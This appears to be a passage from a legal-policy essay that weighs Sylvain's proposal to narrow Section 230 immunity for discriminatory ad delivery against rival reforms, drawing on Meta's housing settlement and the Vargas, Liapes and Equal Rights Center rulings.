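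The researchers also identified weaknesses in the settlement. It counts showings rather than people, so an advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. It also gives every advertisement the same weight, no matter how often it is shown. Using political advertisements as a stand-in, the researchers calculated that Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving out campaigns that account for 79% of all showings. They did not find that Meta had done this.

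Court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026, according to the Department of Justice. *Into the Unknown* (May 2026) describes the system as operating only on Meta's platforms, for age, gender and race. Action on job advertisements has been slower. In 2022, the group Real Women in Trucking complained to the federal employment regulator that Meta's delivery algorithm selected recipients by gender and age. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) lists the complaint as still pending.

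### Is Section 230 the cause?

Sylvain blames Section 230 for the spread of discriminatory advertising. In her 2018 reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Keller applied her point about lawful hate speech to advertising and added that the immunity doesn't cover some of the other conduct Sylvain described. Facebook's software once generated "Jew hater" as an interest that advertisers could target, which was repugnant but broke no law. Targeting ads by race, age or gender is also generally legal outside housing, employment and possibly credit.

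Even for housing, Keller doubted that a company violates the Fair Housing Act by offering a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses. She wrote that if it does, the remedy would be to make Facebook prohibit and remove the offending advertisements, which Facebook said it was already doing. She therefore thought the Section 230 problem might be "largely theoretical". She also argued that Airbnb's use of guests' photographs probably broke no housing law, and that if it did, the *Roommates.com* decision would already deny the company immunity.

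Three later cases test her objection. All three rulings came before discovery, and none found anybody liable.

Vargas, a disabled Hispanic single mother in New York, alleged that Facebook's targeting tools had kept housing advertisements from her. The trial judge, William Orrick, dismissed the case in August 2021, three months before Sylvain's essay appeared. Goldman (2021), in *Facebook Defeats Lawsuit Over Discriminatory Housing Ads*, recounts that Orrick held the plaintiffs lacked the concrete injury required for standing in federal court because they had not alleged that suitable housing was being advertised. According to MediaPost's *Meta Must Face Discrimination Claims Over Former Ad-Targeting Options*, he also held Facebook immune because nobody had to use the tools and they were not "inherently discriminatory".

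In *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), the Ninth Circuit reversed on both points by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Facebook had created the categories, assigned users to them and given landlords menus for excluding people. Facebook argued that *Roommates.com* had forced users to answer discriminatory questions, while its own tools compelled no advertiser to discriminate. The majority found this distinction weak. It also rejected the argument that the tools were neutral because all kinds of advertisers could use them, noting that Facebook allegedly promoted them to the housing industry in particular. The dissenting judge addressed only standing. The ruling is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts.

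Goldman, in *Uh-Oh, the Ninth Circuit Is Messing Again With Its Roommates Ruling*, objects that this reasoning would remove immunity from a platform that merely offers targeting options, even if no advertiser selected them. He treats skewed delivery differently, arguing that if the advertisers did nothing wrong, either Facebook added the illegality or nobody is responsible. This is a good reason to think immunity should be weaker for skewed delivery than for restrictive targeting.

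*Liapes* involved both. Liapes, aged 48, wanted life insurance but missed advertisements that went only to younger people or to men. She sued under the Unruh Act, a California civil-rights law that requires proof of intentional discrimination except in disability cases. The trial court ruled against her, partly on Section 230 grounds. The appeals court reversed in September 2023 and published its opinion, which therefore carries more weight than *Vargas*. It held that she had described intentional discrimination, not merely disparate impact, because Facebook's tools allegedly used age and gender directly. It also held that choosing recipients in this way made Facebook a developer of the content. Goldman (2023), in *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, criticizes the court for treating publishing advertisements like retail sales and for ignoring that insurers routinely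 set prices by age and gender.

The reasoning on immunity also stretches the word "developed" by applying it to Facebook's choice of an advertisement's audience. The insurance advertisements themselves were lawful, and the complaint was about who received them.

In July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court refused to dismiss *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a civil-rights organisation's suit solely over Meta's delivery of college advertisements. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) had examined that delivery. According to Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, whose author used to work for the group leading the suit, the audit found that advertisements for for-profit colleges went disproportionately to Black users and those for public colleges to white users, even with neutral targeting.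 Williams held that Section 230 covers only harms that originate in particular third-party content, whereas this alleged harm came from Meta's steering. She also allowed a claim of disparate impact under the District's Human Rights Act.

The theory could apply beyond jobs, housing and credit. If delivering personalized advertisements is a service that a company must provide equally, someone in the District might be able to challenge the uneven delivery of public-health advertisements, for which Sylvain identified no remedy.

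The three decisions support Keller's view that the immunity often doesn't cover a platform's own conduct. But "largely theoretical" was too strong, because Facebook persuaded the trial judges in *Vargas* and *Liapes* that it was immune, and the plaintiffs had to appeal to get those rulings reversed. Each judge also had a separate reason to dismiss, so removing Section 230 would not have saved either case at that stage.

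A statute could still resolve much of the legal uncertainty. *Vargas* is not binding, Williams's order is one trial judge's ruling, and Meta did not ask her to depart from the narrow reading of Section 230 that she applied. Her reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Fourth Circuit's decision in *M.P. v. Meta*, which treats decisions about what to show to whom as publishing. An amendment could make the law uniform nationwide, which matters most for skewed delivery. It could also reverse the Craigslist ruling, which protects websites that carry housing advertisements a newspaper could not lawfully print.

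But some of the gaps are in the civil-rights laws themselves. Liapes could allege intent because Facebook's system supposedly used age and gender directly. A system that produced the same exclusions using only proxies for those traits might not violate the Unruh Act, and California would then have to change the law to cover it.

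## The proposed reform and its rivals

An amendment could settle the courts' disagreement over targeting and delivery, but only if its wording was clear. Sylvain calls his proposal "simple", yet the essay words it in at least four ways:

1. Platforms would lose their immunity to the extent that their designs produce outcomes that conflict with consumer-protection and civil-rights law.
2. Platforms that know their systems are causing harm, and can stop it, would bear a legal burden to act.
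3. Platforms would have a duty to block or prevent the delivery of content they know to be unlawful.
4. All platforms would have to mitigate the anticipated impacts of their services.

The outcome version removes a defence without creating a new obligation. A plaintiff would sue under an existing law, such as the Fair Housing Act, and the platform's knowledge would be relevant only if that law made it so. The knowledge version, which Sylvain offers as a minimum, would still protect a platform that did not know about the harm. The duty to block is narrower still, because it covers only unlawful content, and much of the discrimination he describes involves lawful advertisements that reach a skewed audience.

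The duty to mitigate is by far the broadest. It requires foresight rather than knowledge, and it could apply to harms that break no other law. Read literally, it would cover false campaign claims, but Sylvain says elsewhere that platforms would have no obligation to remove those, so he probably doesn't mean it literally. He labels the outcome version "my reform proposal", and it fits his examples best. For targeted advertising, he adds a fallback that a platform should not be able to invoke Section 230 at least until discovery has shown how it delivers advertisements.

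Sylvain also writes that reform need not make companies monitor what they publish for illegal content. This may still be compatible with a duty to anticipate harm, because a platform can measure results without reading posts, for instance by counting how many men and women saw a job advertisement.

Sylvain defends the knowledge version as consistent with ordinary law. Tort scholars have long argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent it, and liability for defamation already depends partly on the publisher's state of mind. Section 230 also leaves room for a small duty of this kind. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), two men used a modelling-industry website to lure a woman to an audition, where they drugged and raped her. She alleged that the site's owner knew about the men and warned nobody. The Ninth Circuit let her suit proceed because a warning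 would not have required the company to edit or remove anything. But Sylvain points out that this duty arises only when a company learns of the danger from an outside source.

### Reasonable steps

Danielle Citron's rival proposal, which Sylvain cites with approval, would give immunity only to a platform that "takes reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses of its services" (Citron and Wittes 2017, *The Internet Will Not Break*). Citron and Benjamin Wittes thought Twitter would probably keep its immunity from claims over terrorist accounts, since it had removed almost 377,000 of them in six months. They thought Omegle, which paired strangers for private chats while warning that predators used the site, would probably lose its immunity.

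Under their test, immunity depends on a platform's effort, whereas under Sylvain's outcome version it depends on results. Rewarding effort is closer to what Congress wanted in 1996, when it set out to encourage moderation. It works less well against discrimination, because a platform with a good safety programme might keep its immunity for an advertising system that excluded women.

In *How to Fix Section 230*, Citron recounts that she and Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, considered several further options in 2020. One was to replace the word "information" in the statute with "speech", so that a platform would first have to show that the case concerned speech. Another was to exclude sites that solicit unlawful material or are deliberately indifferent to it. They also refined the reasonable-steps test so that a court would judge a platform's practices as a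 whole rather than its handling of one post.

By 2023, Citron had concluded that the original test was too uncertain. Reasonableness depends on evidence, so almost no suit would end early, and companies could not know in advance what a jury would expect of them. Her new duty of care would apply only to cyberstalking, cyber harassment and intimate privacy violations, such as posting nude images without consent. To keep its immunity in those cases, a platform would have to:

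- give people a way to report abuse, and have a process for dealing with reports;
- try to stop the abuse from recurring;
- keep enough records for victims to identify their abusers;
- remove intimate images, real or fake, that someone shared without the subject's consent;
- remove content that a court has found unlawful.

The FTC or another agency could update these duties. Platforms would keep their current immunity from all other claims, including discrimination claims. Citron says she would also support a separate exception for civil-rights law, and she credits Sylvain's work on algorithmic discrimination.

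### Exceptions for advertisements, design and civil rights

Public Knowledge, a digital-rights group, proposes two changes that don't depend on a platform's effort or knowledge. The first would remove Section 230 immunity for paid advertisements. Platforms choose to carry advertisements and profit from them, every major platform already screens them, and the First Amendment protects commercial advertising less than other speech. The second would clarify that Section 230 does not cover design features that are neither third-party content nor the platform's own expression, such as weak parental controls or obstacles to deleting an account.

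Public Knowledge would keep the immunity for algorithms that select users' posts, including the feeds that Sylvain distrusts, but would expose platforms to liability for the advertising that funds those feeds. This division may be sensible, since his best evidence of unlawful harm concerns advertisements.

Sylvain also says that two bills in the "current session" of the House would impose obligations on companies that know about harmful content and can control its spread, but his footnotes do not match this description. One, the Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act (H.R. 8636), dates from the previous Congress, and he complains that it should have covered all civil-rights laws instead of one that plaintiffs seldom use. The other is the SAFE TECH Act, which was in the Senate. The House bill that was current, the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act (H.R. 5596), appears only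 in a footnote. It would have removed immunity for certain personalized recommendations that contributed to serious physical or emotional injury.

According to a summary that Citron quotes, the SAFE TECH Act would state that Section 230 does not exempt platforms from civil-rights laws. It would make similar exceptions for stalking, harassment, antitrust, human-rights and wrongful-death claims. The summary does not make the civil-rights exception depend on what a platform knows, so the bill resembles Sylvain's outcome version more than the knowledge version he cites it to support. The Civil Rights Modernization Act of 2021, a House bill that Citron describes, dealt more narrowly with targeted advertisements for things such as housing, jobs and financial services.

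The PACT Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would instead require platforms to remove material within four days of learning that a court had ruled it unlawful.

### One job advertisement under each rule

Suppose an employer targets a job advertisement at every adult in a city, but the platform's system shows it to 85 men for every 15 women. A woman who never saw the advertisement sues the platform for discrimination.

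| Rule | Does the platform keep its immunity? |
|---|---|
| Current law | It depends on the court. *M.P. v. Meta* treats decisions about who sees what as publishing, while *Liapes* and the D.C. ruling treat the delivery of advertisements as the platform's own conduct. |
| Sylvain: outcomes | No, if the skew conflicts with civil-rights law. At a minimum, the platform could not use the defence before discovery. |
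| Sylvain: knowledge | Yes, unless it knew about the skew and could have corrected it. |
| Sylvain: duty to block | Probably yes, because the advertisement itself is lawful. |
| Sylvain: duty to mitigate | Unclear. The platform would have to reduce foreseeable skew, but the essay does not say how a breach would affect its immunity. |
| Citron and Wittes | Yes, if it took reasonable steps. The phrase "unlawful uses" fits badly, since the employer did nothing wrong. |
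| Citron: duty of care | Same as current law. |
| SAFE TECH Act | No, for a civil-rights claim. |
| Public Knowledge: paid advertisements | No, because the employer paid for the advertisement. |
| Public Knowledge: design | Unclear. A court would have to decide whether delivery counts as curation. |

Wherever the answer is "no", the plaintiff could continue her case, but she would still need to show that the platform broke a law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal statute on job discrimination, applies to employers, employment agencies and unions, and the platform would deny being any of these. She would also need a baseline audience for comparison. Under the formula in Meta's housing settlement, which sets a 10% limit, the variance would be 35% if men made up half of the baseline audience but only 5% if they made up 80% of it. Even if she proved a disparate impact, the platform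 could try to justify its system as a business necessity.

Most of the evidence on these points would come from discovery. *Written Testimony of Dr. Mary Anne Franks* (2023), prepared for a House subcommittee, argues that discovery can inform legislators, regulators and future plaintiffs even when the person suing loses.

### Complaints and over-removal

The knowledge version brings back the danger described in *Zeran*, that platforms will remove lawful speech whenever somebody complains. Daphne Keller raised this objection to Sylvain in her 2018 reply. The people silenced may belong to the groups Sylvain wants to protect. Public Knowledge says research consistently shows that posts by women, religious minorities, LGBTQ+ people and communities of color are the first that platforms remove or demote.

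Franks disputes that Congress abolished knowledge-based liability. She notes that the statute says "publisher" and omits "distributor", and infers that platforms should still be liable for defamatory posts they know about. Kenneth Zeran made this argument in 1997 and lost. If she is right, courts could adopt much of the knowledge-based version of Sylvain's reform without waiting for Congress, but they would also bring back the problem of false complaints.

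The 2018 sex-trafficking exception provides some evidence of what happens when Congress narrows the immunity. Inserra (2026), in *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation*, a defence of Section 230 for the libertarian Cato Institute, reports that after the exception passed, platforms removed sex education and conversations in which sex workers warned one another about dangerous clients, and some sites closed. His account of the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 is mostly a prediction that it will have similar results. The Act gives platforms 48 hours after a valid report to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, and it has no penalty for fraudulent reports.

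Citron accepts that her duty of care would lead to some wrongful removals. She considers this "a risk worth taking" because abuse also silences people, many of whom close their accounts and stop speaking in public. Her argument is easier to defend for nude images than for unlawful content in general. Removing too many nude images does relatively little harm to public debate, but a false complaint about a post accusing someone of fraud could suppress something people need to know.

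The choice can be harder when the remedy is a change of design. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend impersonated him on Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay men, and according to Inserra more than 1,400 men turned up at Herrick's home and workplace. Citron says that Grindr received over 100 emails about the abuse and refused to block the internet addresses involved. Inserra explains that the company deliberately allowed software that hides a user's internet address because homosexuality is illegal or stigmatized in many places. Grindr might have been able to help Herrick without exposing other users, but the court dismissed his suit under Section 230 before that could be established.

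The over-removal objection to Sylvain's proposal is much weaker for advertisements, because a platform can correct skewed delivery by showing an advertisement to more women instead of taking it down. But under a knowledge standard, a platform could protect itself by never measuring who sees its advertisements. That would reward ignorance, much as *Stratton Oakmont* did, whereas the outcome version would not.

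The PACT Act deals with false complaints better than Sylvain's wording does because it relies on court orders, so a court has already examined the claim. But the victim has to win a case first, perhaps against an anonymous user, and the harmful post can stay up in the meantime. The Act would also do nothing about the job advertisement, because its content is lawful.

### The cost to small services

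Removing the immunity would also raise legal costs for platforms, even those that had done nothing wrong. Inserra cites a 2019 estimate by Engine, a group that supports technology start-ups, that getting a suit dismissed at the start usually costs $15,000 to $40,000. Discovery and a trial can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. A small company might therefore settle a claim it would have won.

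His other figures are less persuasive. He cites a study in which 28% of social media start-ups succeeded, compared with just under 8% of digital-music start-ups, which have weaker protection from liability under copyright law. Music companies must also pay for licences, so the difference cannot all be due to liability for what users post.

Sylvain's essay contains no exemption for small services, although he discusses the concern about them in a later book, *Reclaiming the Internet* (2026). Citron opposes leniency for small platforms because a site with a handful of employees can do serious harm to thousands of women. She suggests Congress might instead let judges decide early, after limited discovery, whether a platform had met its duties. Courts already do something similar when a defendant disputes their jurisdiction. She isn't sure the constitutional right to a jury trial would allow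 such early rulings.

Limited discovery would suit Sylvain's proposal too. In the job advertisement case, a judge could first order the platform to disclose who saw the ad and how the system chose them. This would cost much less than opening all of the company's records and would give the plaintiff the facts she most needs.

Jeff Kosseff, a law scholar at the US Naval Academy, raises a different problem for small companies in *What Was the Purpose of Section 230?* (2023), an invited response to Citron. He considers her duty of care an improvement on the 2017 proposal because platforms could better predict what it required. But he worries that regulators with ties to the largest companies would write rules that only those companies could afford to follow. Congress could reduce this risk by putting more detail in the statute, though the rules would then be harder to update. Kosseff remains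 unconvinced that Section 230 needs to change.

His warning applies even more to Sylvain, who names the FTC as the natural enforcer but does not say what powers or instructions it should have. Citron at least lists the duties an agency would enforce, and she adds that the FTC, with about 1,100 employees, would need more money.

Judging by Kosseff's history of Section 230, a role for an agency is less foreign to the statute than some of its defenders suppose. The original House bill would have barred the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, from regulating online content. The committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills deleted the ban without explanation. But Congress kept a statement that federal policy is to preserve an internet market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation".

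### Where Congress stands

Kosseff also doubts that a majority in Congress could agree on a reform, because some lawmakers want platforms to remove more content and others want them to remove less. Inserra lists bills that would make platforms liable for hosting health misinformation or failing to report terrorist activity, and others that would restrict their freedom to take content down. Public Knowledge reports that Brendan Carr, President Trump's second-term choice for FCC chair, wanted the agency to decide whether platforms were moderating in good faith, but argues that the FCC has no power to do so.

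According to Inserra, only limited restrictions on Section 230 immunity had become law by February 2026. The statute was still in force that August, when the Ninth Circuit ruled on Meta's appeal.

Some members of Congress want to end the statute altogether, and Public Knowledge describes a bipartisan Senate bill that would make Section 230 expire in two years. The platform in the job-advertisement example would then have no statutory immunity, but neither would a local newspaper with a comment section. Expiry would also remove the protection for good-faith moderation, which Citron and Kosseff both want to keep, and could revive the incentive not to moderate that *Stratton Oakmont* created. Sylvain's outcome version would keep that protection except where a platform's design led to a violation of consumer-protection or civil-rights law.
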